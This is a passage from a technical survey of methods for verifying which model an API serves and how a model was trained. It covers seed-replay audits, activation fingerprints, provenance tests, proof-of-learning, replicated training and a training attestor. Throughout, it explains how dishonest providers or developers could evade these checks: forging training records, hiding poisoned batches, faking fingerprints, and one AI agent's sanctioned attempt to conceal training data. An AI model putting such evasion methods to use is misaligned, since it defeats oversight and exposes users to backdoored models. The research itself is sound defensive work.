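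*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, builds on the observation that these choices shift all of a provider's answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few odd ones. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs each answer through the released weights to measure how surprising it is. If an answer has a total surprise of 45, and the model's own answers would average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is (45 − 30)/5 = 3.

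The auditor next adjusts the assumed sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if this count exceeds what the auditor would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers checked the test on 26 endpoints they had reason to think were honest, and its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers with another model's. The test caught these providers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, the MMD test and an older test based on ranking answers by likelihood never caught them. An audit cost less than 16 cents in query fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

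In its one bad failure, the test never caught 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, obtained from the developer's own platform and queried with ordinary user settings. The company designed both the test and the evaluation, so an independent replication would be useful.

Other tests need no weights. When asked for a random number, language models give some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are varies by model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and the like in four languages, and compared how often each answer came up. With all 40 questions, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With only eight of the questions, asked about 120 times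 in total, the rate was 10.6%. The whole survey cost $34.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test in which the auditor also asks for random numbers and strings, but first works out how many queries are needed by measuring how often the genuine model and each likely substitute give an answer that is untypical of the genuine model. Suppose the genuine model does so 1% of the time and the substitute 50%. If the provider sends 30% of queries to the substitute, about 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7% of answers will be untypical. In 40 queries the auditor would expect about six, compared with fewer than one from an honest provider. If the provider sends only 2% of queries to the substitute, the rate is just under 2%, and the auditor needs many hundreds of queries to distinguish it from 1%. The auditor can also use the observed rate of untypical answers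 to estimate how much traffic the provider is diverting.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Queries | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gao and colleagues | Answers from the released weights | About 250 | Typical alteration caught 77% of the time; 5% false alarms |
| Random words, Bruckner | A trusted service running the same model | About 120 | 10.6% equal error rate |
| IRIS, Zhang and colleagues | A trusted service and samples from likely substitutes | Calculated in advance | 30% substitution caught 85% of the time, for models that differ enough; 1.7% false alarms |
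| *API-TAIL* | The released weights | 200 | 10% substitution caught at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms |

These results come from different models and different kinds of cheating, so they cannot be used to rank the tests. A positive result also may not indicate fraud. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same model, which its designers attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. Most customers would not call such differences fraud, although some would want to know about them.

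Bruckner argues that a provider cannot easily fake these habits, because imitating a model's answers to every simple question amounts to running the model. That may be too optimistic, because a forger only has to imitate the model on the kinds of question that auditors ask. In GhostPrint, which the IRIS paper cites, researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to deceive fingerprinting audits. Auditors are better protected if they keep inventing new kinds of question.

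### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Comparing samples is wasteful because language models choose each token partly at random, and the auditor uses most of its queries to average out that randomness. If the provider reveals its random numbers, the auditor can check each token directly.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Token-DiFR, which relies on a common way of choosing tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate them.

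Suppose the model gives "Paris" a score of 5.0, "London" 4.2 and "Rome" 3.0, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3, 1.4 and 0.5. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 5.3, 5.6 and 3.5, so an honest provider returns "London". A provider that had quantized the model might get slightly different scores, such as 5.4, 4.0 and 3.1. Its totals would be 5.7, 5.4 and 3.6, so it would return "Paris". The auditor calculates 5.6 for "London" and 5.3 for "Paris", and records a discrepancy of 0.3.

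The full procedure has five steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns an answer.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the answer together through its own copy of the weights. This takes one pass and is several times faster than writing the answer, because the auditor can process all the tokens in parallel.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that it would have chosen.
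4. If the provider chose the same token, the discrepancy is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The auditor averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest runs on various chips produce.

The last step is necessary because honest runs of the same model can't be expected to match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues compared 100 answers from commercial services with answers from their own copies of the models, and none matched exactly. When honest runs share a seed, however, more than 98% of their tokens agree, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

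This makes it hard for a provider to cheat undetected. A simpler test would average the probabilities that the auditor's model assigns to each token, but a provider using a quantized model can adjust its temperature until that average matches what the auditor expects. In the researchers' experiments, this adjustment made the simpler test nearly as unreliable as guessing but had little effect on Token-DiFR.

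The number of tokens the auditor needs depends on the deviation. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models to check, when the auditor can tolerate false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. The scores are a version of the AUROC measure used for backdoor detectors, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and providers sometimes compress it to save memory.

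| What the provider did | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quantized the weights to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the cache to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues report a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, counting every false-alarm rate equally. The score falls to 0.977 for an auditor who must rarely accuse honest providers. That auditor would do better to collect 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text. This version of the test could not detect the small temperature change because honest runs on different chips varied just as much. The change became detectable when the auditor used the same hardware as the provider.

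Few commercial services tell customers how they turn a seed into random numbers. Auditors can avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for random numbers. In November 2025 the researchers tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model and Silicon Flow's to those of an 8-bit version, roughly as each company had advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of these were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the real model only when a customer asks for temperature zero, which ordinary users seldom do.

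### Activation fingerprints

A model's *activations* are the thousands of intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. They contain much more information than the token itself. Two versions of a model may both write "London", but their activations will differ slightly.

In Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider compresses the activations for each token into a few numbers and sends these with the answer. The provider compresses them by multiplying them by a random matrix that it shares with the auditor, which roughly preserves the distances between different sets of activations. The auditor runs the answer through its own copy of the weights, compresses the activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly, whereas Token-DiFR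 needed hundreds.

Matching activations show only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it chose the words. A provider could have a different model or a human write an answer recommending a particular product, then run that answer through the advertised model and record activations that match the auditor's perfectly. Token-DiFR does check the choice of words, because a planted recommendation would usually contain tokens that the advertised model would not have sampled with the given seed.

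Karvonen and colleagues reply that most cheating is meant to save money, and that a provider gains nothing by running a cheap model if it must also run the expensive one to produce the fingerprints. This is partly right, but reading a finished answer costs less than writing it, as the auditor's own procedure shows. If writing an answer costs the provider $1 with the real model and 10 cents with a cheap one, and reading it with the real model costs 25 cents, the provider can write the answer with the cheap model, read it with the real one to fake the fingerprint, and still save 65 cents. The saving is smaller when the substitute is a quantized copy of the real model, because that costs more to run.

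### Proofs and secure hardware for each answer

An auditor who received a zero-knowledge proof with each answer would not need a copy of the weights, but generating these proofs is still far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,650 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model, and another that takes about 800 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. At 800 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. These measurements date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be many orders of magnitude faster to keep up with a conversation.

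A TEE adds much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had no graphics chip, but NVIDIA's recent graphics chips can run a model inside a TEE. Cai and colleagues measured the effect on one H100 chip serving Llama 3 8B. With a single user, speed fell by about 15%, from 117 tokens a second to 99. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider operates, it fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943. This experiment does not show how much a TEE would slow a frontier model, which needs many chips working together.

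If customers check the attestation from the trusted execution environment (TEE) for every answer, a provider cannot evade it by recognising audit questions or diverting some traffic to another model. Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the main obstacle is that providers must choose to offer attestation, and those with something to hide have the least reason to do so.

### Reference weights come from the developer

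All these methods compare the provider's model with a standard that comes from the developer. For an open model, the standard is the weights that the developer released. If the auditor has checked the signature on those weights and the provider passes, the customer knows that the provider is running the developer's model faithfully.

Token-DiFR, zero-knowledge proofs and TEE attestation protect customers from a dishonest provider but not from a dishonest developer. If the developer planted a backdoor before releasing the weights, the auditor's copy contains it too. A prompt containing the trigger makes both copies misbehave in the same way, so Token-DiFR records no discrepancy. The zero-knowledge proof is still valid, and the TEE still signs the correct hash. But a provider that had fine-tuned the model to remove the backdoor would probably fail the audit.

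In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use replay with shared seeds to catch a hacked server that smuggles out a company's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. This makes the theft at least 200 times slower on one model, because the thief can no longer choose words freely. But they acknowledge the same limit, that the method offers no defence if leaking the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour, since correct inference would then produce the leak.

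Auditors are in a still weaker position when the developer of a closed model also serves it. They have no weights to replay, and the trusted service that Bruckner's test and IRIS use for comparison would normally be the developer's own. An auditor can save a sample of answers and repeat the test later, which would catch a change like the drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers, but the only available explanation for the change would be the developer's. Even a developer's own service may not run its model with the simplest settings. *API-TAIL* reports that one developer's endpoint failed the audit because it strongly discouraged repetition, and passed only after that setting was added to the list of legitimate ones.

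If the developer published a hash of its weights and attached an attestation or a proof to every answer, customers would know that everyone was getting the same model. At most, an outsider can verify that the answers are consistent with the published hash, which could be the hash of a backdoored model.

The attestation also has to cover the software around the model, or a provider could still use a hidden signature check to divert some prompts. Hashing that software only helps if somebody can read its source code, so Cai and colleagues argue that the code needs to be open.

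### Descent from another model

Companies often build a new model by fine-tuning an existing one. The original's licence may require them to say so, and customers have reason to care because the new model can inherit a backdoor from the original. Some searches for backdoor triggers, such as Khilar's, also require knowing which base model to compare with. If a company claims to have trained a model from scratch, others may be able to test that claim.

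If both models' weights are public, the test can be very precise. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a network contains many interchangeable units. If two models started separately, unit 17 of one should be no more like unit 17 of the other than like unit 402. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in the same places. The tester measures how similar the two models are unit by unit, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again after each shuffle. If the unshuffled models are more similar than all 999 shuffled versions, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,000.

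Training two models on the same data does not cause a false positive, since the test depends on their random starting points and not on what they learned. The researchers compared 21 open models in all 210 pairs and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

A copier who knows about the test can shuffle the model's units before release without changing its behaviour. The paper therefore includes a second test that first matches units by their activations and still works if the copier has changed the architecture. Neither test shows which model came first, so the parties also need dated evidence, such as a signature in a public log. The tests also would not be expected to catch a company that started from new random weights and trained on another model's answers.

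A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows why calibration matters. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, made by its competitor Alibaba. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied the claim and said it had developed the model itself. To interpret the correlation, readers would need to know how high unrelated models score on the same measure, since networks trained in similar ways may have similar statistics. The two models also have different architectures, so a dependable comparison would need a test designed for that case.

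A tester who can only query a suspected copy has to rely on its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare how often the suspect and its supposed parent produce the same next token, and use unrelated models to establish how much agreement is normal. On collections totalling more than 600 models, all small by current standards, the test identified 80–90% of the models derived from the parent, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived from it. Those rates are useful for deciding whom to investigate, but they are too low to settle a legal case, since one in every ten to twenty accusations would be wrong.

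Bruckner's survey produced such a lead when a flagship model that a company sold under its own brand gave the same distribution of random words as an open Qwen model. The company might have fine-tuned Qwen, or its service might have been passing queries to Qwen, and the survey results fit both explanations.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) presents a test that looks for traces of the order of the original developer's training data. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and checks whether it rises with the example's place in the order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show no such trend except by chance. For all but six of more than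 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the result would occur by chance less than about once in 100 million times. This version of the test requires the suspect model's token probabilities, but others need only its text. One of the text-only versions works with a few hundred tokens but requires the developer to repeat the last part of its training several times.

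The test assumes that the accuser is honest about its training order. A developer that wanted to accuse a rival falsely could measure the probability the rival's model assigns to each document, sort the documents from least to most probable, and present the result as its training order. The test would then show overwhelming evidence of copying. The accuser could rule this out by publishing a hash of its training order before the rival's model appeared.

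## Checking training by running parts of it again

A test for copied models that relies on the order of the training data works only if the accuser reports that order truthfully. A developer can back up its account by keeping a training transcript, a record of the batches, settings, random seeds and intermediate weights. A verifier can then replay part of the transcript, repeating the recorded computation to see whether it gets the recorded result. Replaying a few segments takes far less computation than retraining the model, and the verifier doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like.

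### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a scheme of this kind for two situations. In one, somebody steals a model and claims to have trained it. In the other, a developer sends parts of a training run to other people's computers and wants to know that they did the work. The scheme has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, for example every 100 steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
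2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and dates it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must either look like random draws from the stated distribution or come from an earlier model with its own proof.
4. The verifier chooses a segment, such as steps 41,200 to 41,300. It loads the weights saved at step 41,200 and trains on the recorded batches.
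5. The verifier measures the distance between its own weights and those saved at step 41,300. It accepts the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance.

The developer can keep the training data private until the verifier asks for a segment. The hashes stop the developer from inventing a suitable dataset at that point.

The check on the starting weights prevents a thief from claiming that a stolen model's weights were a lucky random start. One small image classifier failed this check after seven training steps on average, and a larger one failed after a single step. However, the random layers in which Bogdanov and colleagues hid a backdoor would pass almost as often as honest ones.

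The tolerance is necessary because two computers rarely produce exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, replaying one step gave an error of about 0.001, but replaying the whole run of 78,000 steps gave an error of about 0.96, even with the same starting weights and batches. Settings that make the software more predictable reduced this to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with the larger classifier.

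Short segments avoid most of this problem because each replay starts from saved weights and the errors have little time to grow. But they require more storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it every 100 steps over a 100,000-step run would take 14 terabytes.

The verifier in the original scheme saves computing time by replaying only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. The researchers expected a forged record to contain suspiciously large changes, which this rule would catch.

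### How forged records passed

A year later, the same seven researchers and a new co-author showed that forged records could pass these checks. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to the fixed tolerance and the rule for choosing segments.

A fixed tolerance is too generous when the recorded steps are small. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and an honest step moves the weights by 10. The verifier's replay might differ from the record by 0.1 because of hardware noise, so the step passes. A forger could instead record a step that moves the weights by only 0.4, in a direction unrelated to the data. Even if the replay moves them by 0.4 in the opposite direction, the difference is only 0.8, so this step passes too. A forger can therefore build a false path to a stolen model from many tiny steps, with almost no training. In the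 researchers' tests, such records passed even when the verifier checked every step.

Checking only the largest changes lets the forger control which segments the verifier checks. If the verifier replays the five largest changes in each pass through the data, the forger can do five segments of real training that produce large changes and invent the rest. This deceived the verifier every time in the researchers' tests. Choosing segments at random, after the developer has committed to the record, would remove this control.

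The tolerance is harder to repair. Fang and colleagues tried scaling it to the size of the step, so that the difference between the recorded and replayed changes had to be smaller than either change. In the example, the difference of 0.8 is larger than the change of 0.4, so the forged step fails. The new rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers could not prove that it was the best possible rule or that no new attack would defeat it. A proof would require a good understanding of how much noise to expect at each step, which depends on the chip, the software and the stage of training.

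### When the developer did the work but changed the record

Proof-of-learning counts a forgery as a success only if it takes less work than training the model. This standard makes sense for ownership disputes, because a thief who has to repeat the whole training run gains little from the theft. It works poorly for checking what data a developer used, because a developer that trained on forbidden or poisoned data has already done the training, has genuine checkpoints, and may be willing to do extra work to hide a few batches.

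Yonadav Shavit drew this distinction in a 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. A verifier enforcing such rules needs to know that the developer reported the original record, not just that somebody used the necessary computing power.

In *data forging*, a developer falsifies an otherwise genuine record by keeping the real checkpoints but replacing a batch with different examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. If the replay falls within the tolerance, the developer can deny having used the original examples. Earlier papers claimed that the remaining error was indistinguishable from hardware noise, which would have made any record of training data hard to trust.

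In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both the noise and the forging error in four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, trained on images, text or tables. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise they observed with two common number formats, and about 100 times the largest noise with bfloat16, a less precise format. A verifier who had measured the noise properly would have caught these forgeries.

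Replacing a single example is easier because the others in the batch stay the same. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes about as large as the noise and sometimes ten times larger. With more precise formats, the error ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forgery worked best on examples that the model had already learned, since these barely change the weights, so the forger can swap one for another with little effect.

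This somewhat helps a verifier looking for poison, because a developer that wants to deny using a poisoned example has to forge every batch in which it appeared, including those from when the model was still learning from it and a swap would be easiest to notice. But Suliman and colleagues tested existing methods on models thousands of times smaller than today's language models. They also found that infinitely many batches may have exactly the same effect if the examples can contain arbitrary numbers. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it is infeasible to find such a batch made of valid examples, such as images with valid pixel values.

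Setting the tolerance is also difficult. Suppose a verifier repeats some training on an RTX 4090 chip, sees errors of about 0.00000001, and uses that as its limit. An honest developer that trained on an older V100 chip could produce a record that differs by as much as 0.000001, and the verifier would reject it. Raising the limit to accept that record would also let forged records differ by a hundred times as much.

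### Testing the record through the model's memory

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed tests that check the data record directly. One of them, like the test for copied models, relies on a language model predicting text slightly better soon after training on it.

For example, suppose a developer reports that it trained on certain news articles between its sixth and seventh checkpoints. The verifier runs both checkpoints on those articles and on comparable articles that the record places later in training. If the report is true, the model should improve more on the first group than on the second between the two checkpoints. If the developer used other data and listed the articles only to make the record look acceptable, there should be no such difference. The verifier only has to run the model on the articles, which takes much less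 compute than training it.

The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data. Otherwise it could choose a favourable order after seeing the results.

These tests are good at showing that the developer used the data it declared, but much weaker at showing that it used nothing else. If the developer slips 250 poisoned documents in among millions of declared ones, the declared documents still leave their usual traces, and the verifier can't test the model's memory of the poisoned ones because it doesn't have them. *Training Witnesses* compared its own method with a memory test and reports that the memory test did not reliably detect added data. That comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, but the result fits the reasoning above.

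### Sending the same segment to several companies

A verifier can avoid guessing the right tolerance by having several computers train the same segment and seeing how much the results differ. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for customers who rent computing power from cloud companies, because a dishonest company could add a backdoor while training the customer's model.

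The customer divides the training run into short segments and sends them in turn to a main server. For some randomly chosen segments, it also sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to servers at other companies. It then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Honest servers should return similar models that differ only through ordinary randomness. A server that also trained the model to respond to a trigger should return one that is farther from the others.

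In one experiment, half of the cloud companies were malicious, and each of these planted its own backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of them. It also worked with as few as three servers and against attackers who knew how it operated. The researchers tried attacks on both image and language models. They also showed that a malicious server could evade a widely studied scanner of finished models by using a lower learning rate on its poisoned data, which is a reason customers might prefer this method to scanning.

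The customer can have a sample of the segments retrained instead of paying for several complete training runs. If it sends one segment in ten to two extra companies, it buys about 20% more training. However, it learns nothing about how the main server behaved on the other segments, so a server that cheats on only a few segments has a fair chance of going undetected.

The result depends on the customer supplying the data, the training procedure and the starting weights. It also requires that some of the servers are honest and that the malicious ones don't cooperate or plant identical backdoors. If two of three companies agreed on a backdoor, their models would match and the honest company's model would look like the outlier.

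In this arrangement, the customer acts as the developer because it controls the data, and the cloud companies are its suppliers. The method protects an honest developer from a dishonest supplier, but gives much less protection against a dishonest developer. If the developer poisons the data, every honest server will train the same backdoor into its model, and all the models will agree. A regulator could use replication to check a developer's training, but it would need the developer's data and checkpoints, and would again have to decide whether they were the originals.

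### Replay that matches exactly

If a replay gave exactly the same weights as the original training, the verifier would not need to allow for any error. Most of the error comes from software that chooses the fastest order for adding numbers on a particular chip. Suliman and colleagues found that turning this feature off removed all the error when they repeated the training on the same chip with the same software. On a different chip, the error remained, and in their tests it was larger than with the feature on.

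*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical training results on different chips. The developer trains with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most small differences. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one chip computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The developer therefore records which way it rounded the close cases, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The method produced exact matches across three types of NVIDIA chip, for models with up to 117 million parameters.

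Gensyn instead fixed the order of every addition in OPEN-1B, which allowed exact replay of a much larger model but made training about five times slower.

Exact replay makes data forging much harder because a substitute batch that changes the weights in nearly the same way no longer passes. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof that existing forging methods cannot reach zero error. But the verifier still has to obtain the data and checkpoints, and will usually replay only a sample of the steps. The developer also has to accept slower training or keep more records.

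### Training Witnesses

The method in *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, runs the replay on the developer's own computers during training. The checker and the developer then use the same hardware, which largely removes the problem of noise between different chips. But somebody has to make sure the developer doesn't interfere with the checker.

The checker is a small program called the attestor, which runs beside the training software. Before training begins, it records the starting weights and a hash of the program that performs one training step. It also measures that program's size, because without a size limit a developer could hide a large amount of training data in the code and then truthfully report that none of it appeared in the batches.

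For each training step, the attestor does the following:

1. It records short summaries of the weights, the batch and the optimizer state. The optimizer state consists of running averages from earlier steps that help to determine the next one.
2. After the step, it records summaries of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It draws a random number to decide whether to check the step. In the main tests it checked 1% of steps.
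4. If it checks the step, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared training program on the declared batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

The attestor records the result of each step before deciding whether to check that step, so the developer cannot wait to see which steps are safe to alter. The hashes link the records into a chain, and because the attestor discards each key after use, nobody can sign a new version of an earlier record.

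The attestor needs a summary of the weights that it can compute at every step without slowing training too much. It uses a set of weighted sums called a sketch. For a row of three weights, 5, 4 and 1, one such sum is 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 16. Changing any single weight changes the sum, but somebody could keep it at 16 by raising the 5 to 7 and lowering the 4 to 3. A second sum with different multipliers, such as 2, 1 and 4, would expose that change. To keep both sums the same, a cheat would have to alter all three weights. In general, a change that escapes *l* of these sums must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. The sketch therefore catches edits to only a few weights in a row, and a random check is more likely to notice widespread edits.

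When the developer releases the model, the verifier calculates the sketch of the released weights and looks for it in the chain. It also checks a full hash of the weights and a few individual values. These checks show that the recorded run produced the released model. The verifier doesn't repeat any training. It can check the chain on a single processor core as the records arrive, without storing them all.

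The verifier can also use the chain to check for particular texts. The attestor records a short hash of every fixed-length passage in every batch. A verifier with a copy of a test question can hash it in the same way and look for a match. A match suggests that the question was in the training data, and no match suggests that it was not. If the developer publishes its training data, the verifier can check that the chain contains all of that data and nothing more.

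These searches find only exact wording. A reworded test question has different hashes, and so does a copy with a word changed in every passage. The verifier also needs to know which text to look for. If the training data is private and contains poison that nobody outside the company has seen, the chain will hold the correct hashes of the poisoned text, but the verifier will not recognize them.

### Speed and detection in the tests

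The researchers measured how much time and memory the method added when training language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main test, which divided a model of 2.02 billion parameters between two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown is far smaller than the one reported for OPEN-1B, but OPEN-1B lets an outsider repeat a step on a different computer without relying on the developer's machine.

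These conditions favour the method because chips that share a model spend part of their time waiting for each other, and the attestor can copy data during that time. The researchers also timed only 100 million tokens of training, while a model of this size would need about 40 billion at 20 tokens per parameter, the rate Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has yet shown how the method performs on the thousands of chips that train a frontier model.

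To test detection, the researchers replaced, added or removed training sequences and had the attestor check 1% of steps. It caught nearly all replacements large enough to count as poisoning and reliably detected additions and removals. In a separate test on a model with 100 million parameters, the researchers acted as an attacker who knows the sketch. They tried to change the model's behaviour on selected texts without changing the sketch or the model's ordinary behaviour. Every altered model they reported failed the sketch check.

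### How many altered steps escape

Suppose, as a simplification, that the attestor checks steps at random, each independently with a probability of 1%, and always notices when a step it checks has been altered. One altered step then goes undetected with a probability of 0.99. The probability that 300 altered steps all go undetected is 0.99^300, or about 5%, regardless of the length of the whole training run.

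| Altered steps | Chance that all escape if the attestor checks 1% of steps | Chance that all escape if it checks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

A developer is more likely to escape detection if it puts its poisoned documents into fewer batches, because fewer training steps are altered. If it adds 250 poisoned documents to 250 different batches, it has about an 8% chance of escaping. If it puts them into ten batches, 25 at a time, the chance rises to 90%. In the detection tests, the researchers spread the altered data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch.

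A backdoor learned in ten batches might not be as strong or last as long, but the developer can test that before release. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered steps, the attestor would have to check about 26% of all steps, which would add a lot of computation.

The developer could also try again after being caught, so the method allows one attempt for each registered run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. According to the paper, repeated attempts would be impractical anyway, because a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs on average to escape detection. That estimate seems too reassuring, since by the simplified calculation a developer that altered 300 steps would need about 20 attempts, and one that altered ten would usually escape detection on the first. A verifier should insist on seeing every attempt, including any that the developer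 says ended in a hardware fault.

The assumption that a check always notices an alteration is reasonable for poisoned data, because training on a different batch normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the attestor compares the whole optimizer state. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker if the developer edits only the weights, in a way that leaves the sketch unchanged, because the attestor must then happen to compare one of the altered weights, and it compares only one weight per checked step. If the edit changes 1 million of 2 billion weights, the chance that a check of that step compares an altered one is 1 in 2,000. Since the attestor checks only one step in 100, the guaranteed chance of catching the edit is 1 in 200,000. The researchers' attempts to defeat the sketch suggest that useful edits of this kind are hard to make, but that is experimental evidence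 about one small model.

### Trusting the attestor and the starting weights

All of these probabilities depend on the attestor working as intended. It holds secret keys and makes the random draws, so a developer that could copy the keys or predict the draws could sign a false record. The attestor runs on a machine the developer controls. The researchers protect it by obfuscating its code, which makes the secrets hard to find, and by checking whether anyone has altered the software around it. They describe it as an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify the attestor.

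Part of the attestor has to share a running Python environment with the developer's code, which gives the developer more ways to interfere. The researchers block several known ways of doing this but call the protection "best-effort". They also gave the software to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and told it to produce a valid record that concealed some training data. It tried for eight hours and failed. The researchers say this was not a professional security audit, and a dishonest AI company could put many skilled people and much stronger models to work on the problem for months.

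The attestor could produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly instead of relying on obfuscation. This would remove the need to hide secrets from the developer, but such proofs are much slower. The low overheads in the tests were measured on the obfuscated version.

The verifier also has to know the starting weights and the starting optimizer state. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier can supply the random seed itself. Fine-tuning is harder to check because the starting weights come from an earlier training run. The paper assumes that a verifier who can inspect those weights would see any large amount of undeclared information in them, but a backdoor can be small enough to miss. If a company honestly fine-tunes a backdoored model, the attestor will produce a valid record of every step, but the finished model may still contain the backdoor.

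## Proving training with cryptography or secure hardware

A verifier that replays training needs to see the developer's data and weights, and usually checks only a sample of the steps. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer could keep both secret and still prove that every step was correct. Secure hardware can attest to a whole run with much less overhead, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and whoever has physical access to it.

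### The statement that the developer proves

Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its dataset *D*, its starting weights *W*₀ and a random seed *r*, which determines choices such as the order of the examples. After training, it publishes a commitment to the final weights *W*. It then proves that it knows a *D*, *W*₀, *r* and *W* that match these commitments and satisfy

*W* = Train(*D*, *W*₀, *r*)

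where Train is the algorithm that both sides agreed on. The verifier learns that the equation holds, but nothing else about the data or the weights. If the equation does not hold, the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Cryptographers call this property soundness.

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, did this for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The developer needed close to an hour for the work that depended on the dataset and under ten minutes for the final exchange with the verifier. Neural networks need far more arithmetic, so researchers had to find more efficient ways to prove it.

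### One training step

For example, a model might have a single weight of 3 and predict by multiplying its input by that weight. For an input of 2, it predicts 6. If the correct answer is 10, the error is −4. Multiplying the error by the input gives the gradient, −8, which indicates how to change the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer would store the two weights in tenths, as 30 and 38.

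The developer commits to the example, to both weights and to the values in between: the prediction, the error and the gradient. It then proves that:

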